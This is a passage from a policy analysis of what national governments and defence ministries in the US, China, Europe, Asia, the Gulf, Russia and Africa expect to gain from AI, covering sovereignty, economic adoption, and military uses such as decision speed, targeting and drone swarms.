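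Mei's more original claim is that the name lets existing models and data centres expand as a business, while worries about dangerous machines attach to a future "super intelligence" that the government can deal with later. The order fits this claim poorly, because Trump applied the new name to existing AI, which if anything links the frightening word more closely to the data centres. Mei is more convincing on public opinion, since Trump did complain that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

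Mei also compares the Super Intelligence Force with the cross-ministry groups that Chinese leaders often set up, in which senior officials choose a task and then bring together the departments they need. Mei expects the two countries to compete over development while cooperating against some risks, and thinks the initiative will go to whichever first turns its advantage in AI into national strategic capability. Mei does not explain how AI leads to national power, a gap also found in many American texts.

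Mei is one commentator and does not speak for Beijing, but the article shows how race framing spreads, because Mei sees a national mobilisation in an order that Trump had partly settled by an online poll. Rendall and colleagues worry about this kind of reaction. They think China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

### What would settle the dispute

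An official AGI target with a deadline, a budget and a responsible ministry would be strong evidence that China is racing to build AGI, because Chinese planners attach such details to things they want done. An internal speech by Xi telling officials that the first country to reach AGI would hold a permanent lead would also be strong evidence. More speeches by company executives would add little evidence.

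Chinese laboratories publish many of their best models, which helps rivals as well as customers. If several of them stopped at about the same time, and the state began to restrict their researchers' travel and publications, the comparison with nuclear weapons would be much stronger. One company closing its models would mean little, since it might just want to charge for them.

The most useful evidence of what China wants from AI would be how its government uses chips when it has more of them. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If scarcity is what has kept China out of a race, officials would probably direct much of any new supply to one or two laboratories for very large training runs. If they mainly want AI throughout the economy, they would probably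 send most of the chips to cloud companies that rent them to ordinary firms.

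## What do other governments expect to gain?

The United States and China both have companies at or near the frontier of AI. Most other governments have to plan around models, chips and cloud services that foreign firms control, and their hopes for AI depend a good deal on how they view that reliance. Some want to rely less on foreign suppliers, some want to adopt AI quickly, whoever made it, and a few want to earn money by hosting it. None of the governments discussed here claims a decisive advantage for its own country, though European politicians worry about someone else having one.

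| Main aim | Governments | How AI would bring the gain | Feared cost of falling behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sovereignty | European Union, France, Germany | Home-grown models, chips and data centres keep income and control in Europe | Shrinking industry and exposure to foreign pressure |
| Growth and adoption | Japan, South Korea, India | AI raises output per worker in many trades | Slower growth, too few workers or too few jobs |
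| A place as a hub | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Capital and cheap energy attract AI companies | Continued reliance on oil |
| Technological independence | Russia | Domestic products replace what it cannot buy | Dependence on hostile states |
| Development | Thirteen African countries and the African Union | AI lets poor countries skip stages of development | Being left out of another industrial revolution |

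Governments mix these aims. South Korea, for example, funds both its own models and AI adoption. Britain and Singapore, which rewrote their strategies after ChatGPT's release, would fit best in the growth group.

### Sovereignty in the European Union

AI sovereignty is a state's ability to run and shape the AI it relies on without depending on foreign firms or governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, focused on investment in its first AI strategy, published in April 2018. It called for more than €20 billion a year of public and private money over the following decade.

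The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) aims to make Europe "a leading AI continent". The Commission argues that the race for leadership "is far from over" and that Europe can catch up if it adds computing power. Europe's most powerful public supercomputers for AI have up to 25,000 advanced processors each. The Commission wants up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each, so that European companies can train frontier models at home. It hopes to raise €20 billion for them, as part of a €200 billion investment drive that relies largely on private money. It also wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Permits for a data centre often take four years or more, so that target depends on faster permitting as much as on money.

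In *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"* (2025), the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM judged the plan unlikely to make Europe more competitive because it relied on earlier initiatives and offered nothing groundbreaking. Progress since then has been slow. The Commission meant to open the official call for gigafactories at the end of 2025 but was still about to do so in June 2026. By then it had a lower minimum size for them, equivalent to 75,000 processors, though more powerful chips may explain part of the drop.

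The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) focuses on adoption. Only 13.5% of EU businesses were using AI in 2024. The Commission asks companies and public bodies to consider AI first when solving problems, and to choose European products. It expects some of the largest gains in manufacturing, which employs 30 million people and has been losing production to cheaper countries. One method is the digital twin, a computer model of a machine or factory that engineers can use to test changes before making them or to spot parts about to fail. The emphasis on ordinary firms is close to Ding's theory, but the Commission found only about €1 billion for the strategy from its own programmes.

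By June 2026 the tone was more pessimistic. According to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the EU depends on outsiders for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three American firms hold more than 70%. The Commission warns that unless Europe closes its innovation gap, it risks "a structural erosion of its industrial and technological base", which suggests a gradual economic loss that Europe could in principle still reverse. The Commission estimates that Europe needs another €120 billion for chips, around €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €100 billion for its cloud and AI projects and €2 billion for open-source software. Most of this €422 billion would come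 from investors who have not yet committed it.

### France and Germany

Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote the report behind France's first strategy in March 2018. He wanted the country to concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defence, and argued that Europe should act together, partly to become independent of American and Chinese platforms. The first phase, up to 2022, had a budget of €1.85 billion, according to the OECD's *National Strategy on AI* (2025), and paid for research institutes, professorships and a supercomputer. A report by the French Sénat, the upper house of parliament, puts the cost of the strategy so far at €2.4 billion.

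The third phase began in 2025. In *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), ministers compared the strategy to a rocket that has ignited and now has to reach orbit. They wrote that France and Europe could not let others leave them behind, and called technological domination "the new mother of battles". They seem to be describing a decisive advantage held by someone else. The measures that follow are much more ordinary, and aim to spread AI through society without creating a new divide between people who can use it and people who cannot.

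The adoption plan, *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), targets firms that do not know what AI could do for them or where to begin. By 2030 the government wants every large company, 80% of small and medium-sized ones and half of the very smallest to be using AI. The French government's press release *France 2030* (2026) announced 28 more winners of a competition for AI "pioneers", which suggests that ministers still want to support invention as well as adoption.

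*La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review of the strategy's earlier phases by France's state auditors, the Cour des comptes, finds that the country's standing in AI research and higher education keeps improving, with some limits. Spreading AI through the economy became the main aim only in 2023, and the auditors now want the government to consolidate its successes and broaden the policy.

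Germany's first AI strategy, of November 2018, promised €3 billion by 2025 and a brand, "AI made in Germany". The High-Tech Agenda of July 2025, which covers several technologies, aims for 10% of economic output to be produced with AI by 2030. This is an economic target, but almost any firm that uses a chatbot could count some of its output as AI-based. Germany and France have since worked on the subject together. *Dialogue franco-allemand des dirigeants sur l’intelligence artificielle pour l’industrie* (2026), a report by company leaders, calls for a "sovereign and competitive" European AI ecosystem and covers health, manufacturing, media and energy.

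### Why dependence is an economic and a security problem

A June 2026 argument in the French parliament shows how easily the two problems merge. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, the record of a question to the government, the US administration had just forced Anthropic to reserve its Mythos model for American citizens. Trump had signed a voluntary scheme for such models less than two weeks earlier. The deputy Xavier Albertini complained that tools used across Europe had stopped working overnight, and concluded that AI was no longer a market but a weapon.

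Roland Lescure, France's economy minister, expected Washington to adjust the decision within days, because it also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees and pushed companies everywhere to do without the product. He still said that France would invest more in its own AI and that its domestic intelligence service would replace the American data company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision.

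If a foreign supplier cuts off access to its AI, a manufacturer loses a tool it has built its work around, and an intelligence service loses the ability to search its files. Even without a cut-off, a dominant foreign supplier can raise its prices, which is an economic cost, or a foreign court can demand its data, which is a security risk. A European data centre helps with all of these problems, so an economics ministry and a defence ministry can support the same budget for different reasons. A leaflet on the European Commission's 2025 plan gives both reasons, covering productivity in one paragraph and the global balance of power in the next. If Trump's export programme succeeds, it will deepen the dependence that the Commission wants to escape.

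Tran writes that a public service changing cloud providers may have to rewrite its applications, transfer its data, replace the systems that check users' identities, and retrain its staff. A state can therefore have full legal authority over a service and still be unable in practice to leave the contract.

The economic and security pictures lead to different choices when the European product costs more. Suppose a ministry pays €10 million a year for an American service and a European equivalent costs €12 million. If losing the service would cost €50 million, and the European one carries no such risk, the extra €2 million is worth paying once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 4%. A ministry that handles school timetables may put the loss far lower and buy American, while an intelligence service will pay the premium even if it thinks a cut-off is very unlikely. A preference for European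 products can also slow adoption, which the Commission wants to speed up.

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act runs into this difficulty. It would require public bodies to assess how much sovereignty each use of the cloud needs, on a four-level scale. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argues that the Commission presents reliance on foreign clouds as a question of sovereignty but then treats it as an information-security risk, and expects the law to preserve the status quo. This criticism seems sound, because security concerns justify a European supplier for the most sensitive work, but a European cloud industry large enough to compete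 would also need orders for less sensitive work.

Tran cites research by the political scientist Daniel Mügge, who found that EU debates on AI sovereignty generally give more weight to legal independence and competitiveness than to citizens. A French platform could replace an American one and enrich its French owners without giving patients or workers any more say in how it operates.

Sovereignty in one layer can also hide dependence in another. A French deputy pointed out in a question published by the Assemblée nationale that the main investors in Mistral AI, the country's leading developer of LLMs, are not European. He also noted that the government had promised civil servants a "sovereign" assistant by the end of 2026 without saying where it would run. The €109 billion of AI investment that Macron announced in February 2025 included tens of billions from the United Arab Emirates. Courbe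 (2026), who heads the economy ministry's directorate for business, defines sovereignty in *Maîtriser le numérique pour rester souverains* as reducing dependencies, which is a more realistic aim than removing them.

### Growth and adoption in Asia

Japan's main worry is how little its people use AI. Its AI Strategy 2019 concentrated on training, with a target of 250,000 people a year able to apply AI in their own fields. An act that parliament passed in May 2025 promotes AI research and use, sets no fines for companies, and describes the technology as a foundation of the economy that also matters for national security. The cabinet's basic plan of December 2025 aims to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. It seeks ¥1 trillion of private investment and wants 80% of the public to use AI eventually. A government survey had found that about 27% of Japanese people had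 used generative AI, against 69% of Americans and 81% of Chinese. Japan's workforce is shrinking, so it needs each worker to produce more, whether or not it has rivals.

South Korea is more concerned with rank. Its 2019 strategy promised economic effects of up to 455 trillion won by 2030. In September 2024 the government added the aim of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027, and President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has kept the top-three goal. In practice that means third place, behind the United States and China, a position French ministers already claim in one ranking. To get there, Lee promised 100 trillion won of public and private investment and tripled the AI budget for 2026 to about 10 trillion won. The government also supports a few teams of companies building Korean models, and expects the models to reach 95% of the performance of the leading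 foreign ones.

Lee was asking parliament for money in November 2025 when he said that a country a day late in the age of AI falls a generation behind. Taken literally, this is the logic of the intelligence-explosion argument, but a model 95% as good as the best would be a poor investment for a government that believed the winner would take all. It makes sense for a government that wants a good product in Korean, under Korean control, for factories and ministries to use.

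India's first AI strategy, *#AIforAll*, published by the government's policy institute NITI Aayog in 2018, proposed that India become an "AI garage", building cheap solutions for health, farming and education that other developing countries could reuse. It took its main figure, an extra $957 billion for the economy in 2035, from the consultancy Accenture. In 2025 NITI Aayog estimated that AI adoption could add $500 billion to $600 billion by the same year. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the estimated gain fell by about 40% while the technology improved enormously. Such figures depend heavily on the consultants' assumptions and are best not read as forecasts that the government has tested.

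The Indian government's greatest fear is unemployment. ORF's *AI and national strategies*, an early comparison of 12 strategies by an Indian research institute, warned that governments that could not provide jobs for the young would face a political backlash. India has a large industry that writes software and answers customer calls for foreign firms, and AI agents can now do much of this work. NITI Aayog responded in October 2025 with a plan to create new jobs in AI services. The finance ministry's Economic Survey of January 2026 favoured small models built for particular tasks over an expensive pursuit of frontier models. India therefore expects an economic advantage, mainly from adopting AI, though the state also rents out subsidised processors so that Indian companies can train their own models.

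### Hubs in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in October 2017 and later published a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031. Its opening objective is to build a reputation as an AI destination, and it promises up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of extra growth. Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aims to rank the country among the top 15 in AI by 2030, with 75 billion riyals (about $20 billion) of investment and 20,000 specialists.

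The Emirati and Saudi governments have money to invest, cheap energy and land. They expect these to attract data centres, foreign companies and skilled people, who will pay for services and start businesses. The state-backed projects of 2025 fit this plan. Abu Dhabi is building a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, where OpenAI is the best-known customer, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain. If the plans fail, both countries will remain dependent on oil as demand for it weakens. The advantage they seek is economic, but not quite the kind Ding describes, because a data centre that serves foreign customers employs few people and may do little for productivity in local firms.

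A hub also has to stay on good terms with its suppliers. Washington decides which advanced chips the Gulf states may import, so their position rests on the kind of dependence that Europe is trying to reduce. The Gulf campuses are also within range of Iranian drones, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists Iran's targeting of data centres with drones among the ways one state can reduce another's AI capability.

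### Independence under sanctions

Russia adopted its AI strategy by presidential decree in October 2019. The strategy called joining the world leaders in AI a necessary condition of technological independence, so the idea predates the sanctions that followed the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Vladimir Putin amended the text in February 2024, when Russia could no longer legally buy the best chips. The new version lists restrictions by "unfriendly" states among the obstacles and sets targets for 2030. AI should add a cumulative 11.2 trillion roubles to GDP, up from 0.2 trillion in 2022. The country's supercomputers should reach a combined exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second), up from 0.073 exaflops in 2022.

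The government set these targets itself. The computing target is modest, since a single European supercomputer, JUPITER, had reached an exaflop by the end of 2025. Russia could therefore gain the independence it wants and still fall further behind.

Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's AI sovereignty as the share of its total AI computing that comes from its own sources. They treat the total as a rough indicator of its national power in AI. A country with one unit of computing, all domestic, is 100% sovereign. A country that uses ten units, four of them its own, is 40% sovereign but has four times as much domestic computing and ten times as much in all. They compare AI to combat aircraft, where a state that buys foreign jets may have a strong air force until the seller withholds spare parts. They have not yet used data to test their hypothesis that states without AI sovereignty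 risk being at a disadvantage.

### Development in Africa

Many African governments hope that AI will let them skip stages of development, as mobile phones did. A clinic without a specialist could use AI to read scans, for example, and a farmer could get advice in a local language. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, July 2026) examines how widely governments share this hope. It covers the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and statements that the African Union and ten states made between 2023 and 2026.

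They coded each strategy for tone (enthusiastic, cautious, or "instrumental" if it treats AI as a tool that needs management), emphasis on development, attention to safety and detail of implementation plans. All 14 documents scored "high" on development. Nigeria connects AI with its ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy, several times its present size, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. The tone was instrumental in seven of the 13 countries, enthusiastic in four and cautious in only two, South Africa and Morocco.

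Attention to safety varied far more, as the scores show.

| Attention to safety | In strategies | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

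Nine countries appear in both columns. Four of them (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) score lower in speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa scores higher. Leaders may prefer to talk about opportunity in public, but 35 texts average only about three per government, and one investment conference could change a country's score. Iluobe and Selvan also don't report having a second reader code the documents independently. In their text, they group Ethiopia with the countries that focus on adoption, although they gave its strategy a medium-high score for safety, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the position of any one country.

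AI risks can be divided into "proximate" ones, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and job losses, and "structural" ones, which include the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology and advanced AI with harmful goals. African governments write mostly about proximate risks. Kenya is a partial exception, since its strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of platforms. Dependence on foreign technology, which is central to the European Commission's policy, is therefore a minor theme in Africa, even though the continent produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning models.

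Poverty explains some of this. A government that cannot supply reliable electricity has more urgent problems than the nationality of its cloud provider, and if foreign AI is the only kind available, refusing it would mean having none. Near-term harms also have victims who complain, including politicians shown in deepfakes. Iluobe and Selvan accept these reasons but consider them incomplete, because governments are now choosing infrastructure and standards that will be hard to change later. Their study opens with a remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, "Our slumber worries me more than AI", which shows why many leaders are in a hurry anyway.

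## What do defence strategies promise from military AI?

Defence ministries hope that AI will let commanders decide faster than their enemies, help sensors detect more, put large numbers of cheap drones in the field, and reduce the need for staff and spare parts. Most ministries mention all of these gains, but each tends to stress the one that makes up for what its forces lack. The Pentagon, for example, has money but wants faster decisions, and Japan stresses reducing the need for staff because it cannot find enough recruits.

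### Spare parts and drone footage

The first American defence AI strategy, of 2018, was mostly about routine work. In its public summary, the Department of Defense promised software that would pick out useful information in images, warn pilots and drivers of hidden dangers, take over repetitive office tasks and predict when parts would fail. The Air Force and a Pentagon innovation unit were already working on predictive maintenance for aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. Such software compares readings from a working engine with those from engines that later broke down, so that mechanics can replace a part before it fails. If better maintenance raised the number of aircraft ready to fly on an average day from 60 to 66 in a fleet of 100, the air force would have a tenth more usable aircraft without buying any.

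The department also expected AI to change "the character of the future battlefield", a more modest claim than it sounds. In military writing, the character of war is the way people fight in a given period, and it changes with every major weapon. Officers contrast it with the nature of war, which they regard as permanent. The department's examples in 2018 were nearly all improvements to jobs that the armed forces already did.

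### Decision advantage, step by step

The US Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) groups these gains under the term "decision advantage". It defines this as "a competitive condition" with five outcomes: better understanding of the battlefield, more adaptable planning, fast and precise kill chains (the steps from detecting a target to hitting it), dependable supply and efficient administration. The definition is loose, since efficient administration is useful even without an adversary. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, was clearer about the size of the gain. According to ExecutiveGov's *Kathleen Hicks Unveils DOD's Data, Analytics & AI Adoption Strategy*, she said AI gives the forces "even better decision advantage than we already have today".

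The theory behind the term comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the loop faster can act again before its opponent has worked out what happened, but neither side gains an advantage if both speed up equally. Chinese military writers use the same theory. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American study of writing about China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), found that these writers expect AI to speed up the whole loop, from collecting intelligence to making decisions.

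Suppose an army is hunting a mobile missile launcher. The times below are invented, but they show where AI can and cannot help.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone films the area and sends the pictures | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Bandwidth and jamming |
| An analyst or a program finds the launcher | 20 minutes | 1 minute | Quality of the training data; decoys |
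| Staff or software match it with a weapon in range | 5 minutes | 1 minute | Systems that cannot exchange data |
| An officer approves the strike | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | Law and the officer's judgement |
| The weapon flies to the target | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | Distance |
| Total | 40 minutes | 17 minutes | |

The software does its two steps more than twelve times as fast, but the whole chain is only about 2.4 times as fast because the other steps still take 15 minutes. A launcher that can fire and drive away within ten minutes escapes at either speed, while one that needs half an hour is now at serious risk.

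Communications limit the speed of the first step. The Department of Defense acknowledged that some users have plenty of data and fast computers, while others work with "limited bandwidth at the tactical edge", meaning near the fighting. If jamming stretches the first step from 5 minutes to 28, the AI-assisted chain takes 40 minutes, as long as the old one did in good conditions. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by putting the software on the drone, which then sends a few coordinates instead of video. But a small drone can carry only a small computer, so it must run a weaker model.

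Good data matter even more, and the 2023 strategy places them at the base of a pyramid, beneath analysis and AI. Suppose a program finds 95% of launchers and wrongly identifies one in every thousand other vehicles as a launcher. In an area with 20 launchers and 50,000 other vehicles, it will report 19 real launchers and about 50 false ones. One officer who spends six minutes on each report needs almost seven hours to check them all. The army can add officers, wait for a second sensor to confirm each report, or let officers approve reports with a quick click, which raises the question of what human control of weapons means in practice.

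An enemy can also set out inflatable decoy launchers or interfere with the software. CNA reports that Chinese writers expect armies to block, degrade and manipulate each other's data and algorithms. Under the data-quality guidance in the Pentagon's 2023 strategy, officials should ask whether anyone could alter or "poison" the data in transit.

The saving in staff may prove larger than the saving in time. In 2024 Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had roughly matched the output of one with about 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller cell used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It matched the larger cell's output in exercises, where the headquarters was not under fire and nobody was seriously trying to corrupt its data, so the saving would probably be smaller in a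 war.

### Joining sensors to weapons in Britain and NATO

Britain's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 aimed to make the Ministry of Defence the "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size". The phrase "for our size" rules out supremacy as the goal. The strategy separated "AI Now", mature tools that the forces could adopt immediately, from "AI Next", research that might produce larger changes. It listed decision advantage among the benefits, alongside efficiency and new capabilities.

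The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 was bolder, largely because of Ukraine. Its three reviewers, led by the former NATO secretary-general George Robertson, described technology as changing warfare more profoundly than ever before, and the government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. One result is a "digital targeting web", which ministers promised for 2027 at a cost of £1 billion. A satellite or ship might detect a target, which the best-placed drone, F-35 or cyber unit would then attack. In the launcher example, the web would match weapon to target faster, and the weapon's flight may also be shorter because commanders would have more weapons to choose from.

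The same idea is harder for NATO to carry out, because 32 armed forces have to exchange data between systems they bought separately. NATO defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021 and published only a summary. They expected AI to strengthen the allies' technological edge but also speed up the threats against them. The July 2024 revision added generative AI (systems such as LLMs that produce text or images), called for a network of test centres across the alliance, and warned of disinformation made with AI. In 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir. The purchase will do more for decision speed than either strategy, though it ties European headquarters more closely to an American supplier.

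### The "AI-first" force

In September 2025 Trump authorised the Defense Department to call itself the Department of War. The following January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy as a six-page memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth, to commanders and agency heads. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". In 2018 the Pentagon had mostly wanted to add AI to existing work. Hegseth told commanders to ask how they would have designed that work if AI had existed at the time, and then to rebuild it that way.

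Much of the plan consists of seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who must show first results within six months. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". That is plausible for software, such as reprogramming a jammer against a newly discovered radar, but not for building a new missile. GenAI.mil, one of the administrative projects, gives the department's three million soldiers and civilians access to commercial AI models.

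Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. Rival militaries can use publicly released models too, so under this plan the Pentagon's advantage has to come from using them better. He named several American strengths that could provide this advantage, including computing power, capital markets and operational data from two decades of fighting that "no other military can replicate". But years of footage of pickup trucks in Iraq and Afghanistan are probably a poor guide to recognising Chinese destroyers or mobile launchers under camouflage nets.

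One of his headings is "Speed wins", and he accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" as smaller than those of moving too slowly. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. He listed the department's testing rules among the barriers. In the launcher example, the army learns through testing that most of the program's reports are false. A force that skips testing may field the software months earlier and discover the false reports in combat.

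In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University see "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority" in the planned use of commercial LLMs such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Their concern is reasonable even if a person makes every final choice, because a staff officer who asks a model for three possible plans has let its output determine which plans the general will see. The US defence department had already written in 2018, before LLMs, that AI could suggest new options to commanders.

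The Chief Digital and AI Office, which is in charge of these projects, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. The Pentagon said only the name had changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts urged the office to tell the public more about its work, as its predecessor had done.

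### Cheap drones in large numbers

Pilots can fly cheap drones without AI. They normally steer by radio, one pilot to each drone, and can lose the drone if an enemy jams the link. AI software that can navigate and recognise a target on its own makes the link less important and lets one person direct many drones at once.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to unite the American services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. A full combatant command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The officials want cheap unmanned systems that the forces can keep replacing, "while winning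 the cost exchange".

The cost exchange is the cost of an attack compared with the cost of stopping it. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at $30,000 each, or $3 million in total. A defender who fires a $1 million missile at each drone spends $100 million and soon runs out of missiles. If the defender instead develops small interceptor drones that cost $5,000 each and uses two against each attacking drone, the defence costs $1 million, a third of what the attacker spent. This advantage is large but can disappear within a single round of engineering, as Ukraine and Russia have repeatedly found.

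The project's name illustrates the same lesson, perhaps by accident. Hegseth named it Project Agincourt after the 1415 battle in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in heavy armour, but, as Vincent points out, France went on to win the war.

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review sets out a plan for the army in which crewed vehicles such as tanks would provide about 20% of its fighting power, reusable drones 40%, and shells, missiles and one-way drones the remaining 40%. The government also promised to make the army ten times more lethal, although it is unclear how anyone would measure that.

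In *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, the technology scholar Jutta Weber (2023) argues that armies and arms makers portray autonomous weapons as precise and clean, although they could become weapons of mass destruction. Both descriptions could be true, because a swarm that strikes each individual accurately could still kill a very large number of people.

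### "Intelligentised" warfare

*China's National Defense in the New Era*, published by the State Council Information Office in 2019, gives AI only a few lines. It says that AI, quantum information, big data and similar technologies are entering military use faster and faster, that war is becoming "informationized", and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Soon afterwards it admits that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" and faces a widening technological gap. The PLA had not yet completed mechanisation, the stage of tanks and engines, which the white paper aimed to finish by 2020.

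Many analysts translate the Chinese 智能化, meaning "becoming intelligent", with the clumsy word "intelligentized". The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* uses it and traces a change between two Chinese defence white papers. The 2015 paper described weapons as becoming intelligent, stealthy and unmanned, while the 2019 paper applied the idea to warfare itself.

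Masaaki Yatsuzuka examined the new phrase for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. PLA thinkers divide military history into stages, each with its own strategy. From the early 2000s they emphasised the networks that link weapons, units and headquarters. In the new stage, AI would also interpret the information those networks carry. Wang Peng, a senior PLA staff officer, argued that armies would fight for "control of intelligence" as they had fought for control of the sea and the air. An air force has control of the air when it can fly and its enemy cannot. By analogy, an army would have control of intelligence when its own systems could perceive and decide while the enemy's could not perceive or were deceived.

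This is the clearest claim in any major power's military writing that AI will bring a new kind of war. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, links it to an older Chinese doctrine of attacking the systems that hold an enemy force together. If a strike on sensors, communications and command succeeds, the PLA may not need to destroy many ships and aircraft. On this reasoning, future command networks will be so large and complex that only AI could analyse and attack them quickly enough.

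Yatsuzuka was unsure how clearly PLA writers distinguished intelligent from informationised war, and noted that they often cited American and Russian plans as the model to follow. A later study, NIDS (2022), describes a growing expectation in the PLA that intelligentised warfare would give it an advantage in future wars. Yuan, in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reads the programme as a search for a decisive edge over the United States. This goes well beyond the 2019 white paper, which portrays an army trying to catch up.

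The PLA's requests for proposals suggest that its aims for AI are similar to the Pentagon's. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests published in 2023 and 2024, focusing on AI for command, communications, intelligence and targeting, which the Pentagon also wants to speed up. The collection would not include secret purchases, but a published request is at least a sign that the buyer expects to spend money.

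Chinese officers and engineers have also written frankly about the obstacles to military AI. CSET collected 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, engineers and academics. Sam Bresnick emphasises China's dependence on foreign chips, possible shortages of skilled staff and the PLA's centralised command. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, he suggests that centralisation may keep the PLA from making good use of decision-support software. A local commander who receives a target within a minute but has to ask a distant headquarters for permission spends most of the time waiting.

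Some of the Chinese writers CNA studied expect AI to strengthen the advantage of moving first. If two opposing armies both believed this, each would have a reason to attack early in a crisis. According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, many Chinese defence experts fear rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war.

### Countries short of recruits or suppliers

Japan's defence ministry published its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. It focuses on using AI in seven areas: target detection, information analysis, command, logistics, unmanned systems, cybersecurity and office work. The country's low birth rate explains much of the interest. In the year to March 2024, the Self-Defense Forces recruited only about half the people they wanted. The 2026 budget includes about ¥100 billion for a coastal defence system using aerial, surface and underwater drones,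 which would need far smaller crews than ships.

Japan has also faced a cost disadvantage against drones in peacetime. Yatsuzuka describes how its fighters had to take off in response to a small Chinese drone near the disputed Senkaku Islands in 2017 and a suspected Chinese reconnaissance drone in 2018. Each flight costs far more than a small drone. Some PLA authors hope that unmanned patrols will let China assert its maritime claims with fewer people and less public pressure at home and abroad.

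South Korea, which relies on conscripts, has an even worse shortage of young men. Its Defence Innovation 4.0 plan of 2023 proposes to move from remotely controlled systems to partly and then fully autonomous ones. In both countries, AI may only make up for missing personnel and keep the effective size of the armed forces from shrinking.

France worries more about depending on foreign suppliers. In 2019 the armed forces ministry's priorities for AI included decision support, intelligence, cyber defence and logistics, and in 2024 it set up an agency for defence AI with about €300 million a year. Sébastien Lecornu, then the minister, wanted France to be first in Europe and among the top three in the world. In December 2025 the ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral AI, which will give French officers much the same kind of LLM that American officers use, from a company that the US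 government cannot order to cut off their access.

### A change in degree or a new kind of war?

| Document | Gain it stresses | Scale of change |
|---|---|---|
| US strategy summary, 2018 | Better sensing and maintenance, less routine work | Mostly degree |
| US adoption strategy, 2023 | Faster and better-informed decisions | Degree |
| US "AI-first" strategy, 2026 | Speed of adoption, agents and swarms | New character of war within a decade |
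| China's defence white paper, 2019 | Intelligent and unmanned weapons | New form of war, still to come |
| British AI strategy, 2022 | Better decisions and efficiency | Degree now, perhaps more later |
| British defence review, 2025 | Connected sensors and weapons, drones | New character of war, already visible in Ukraine |
| NATO strategies, 2021 and 2024 | Common standards and faster adoption | Degree |
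| French strategy, 2019, and agency, 2024 | Decision support and independence | Degree |
| Japanese AI policy, 2024 | Fewer staff, better detection | Degree |

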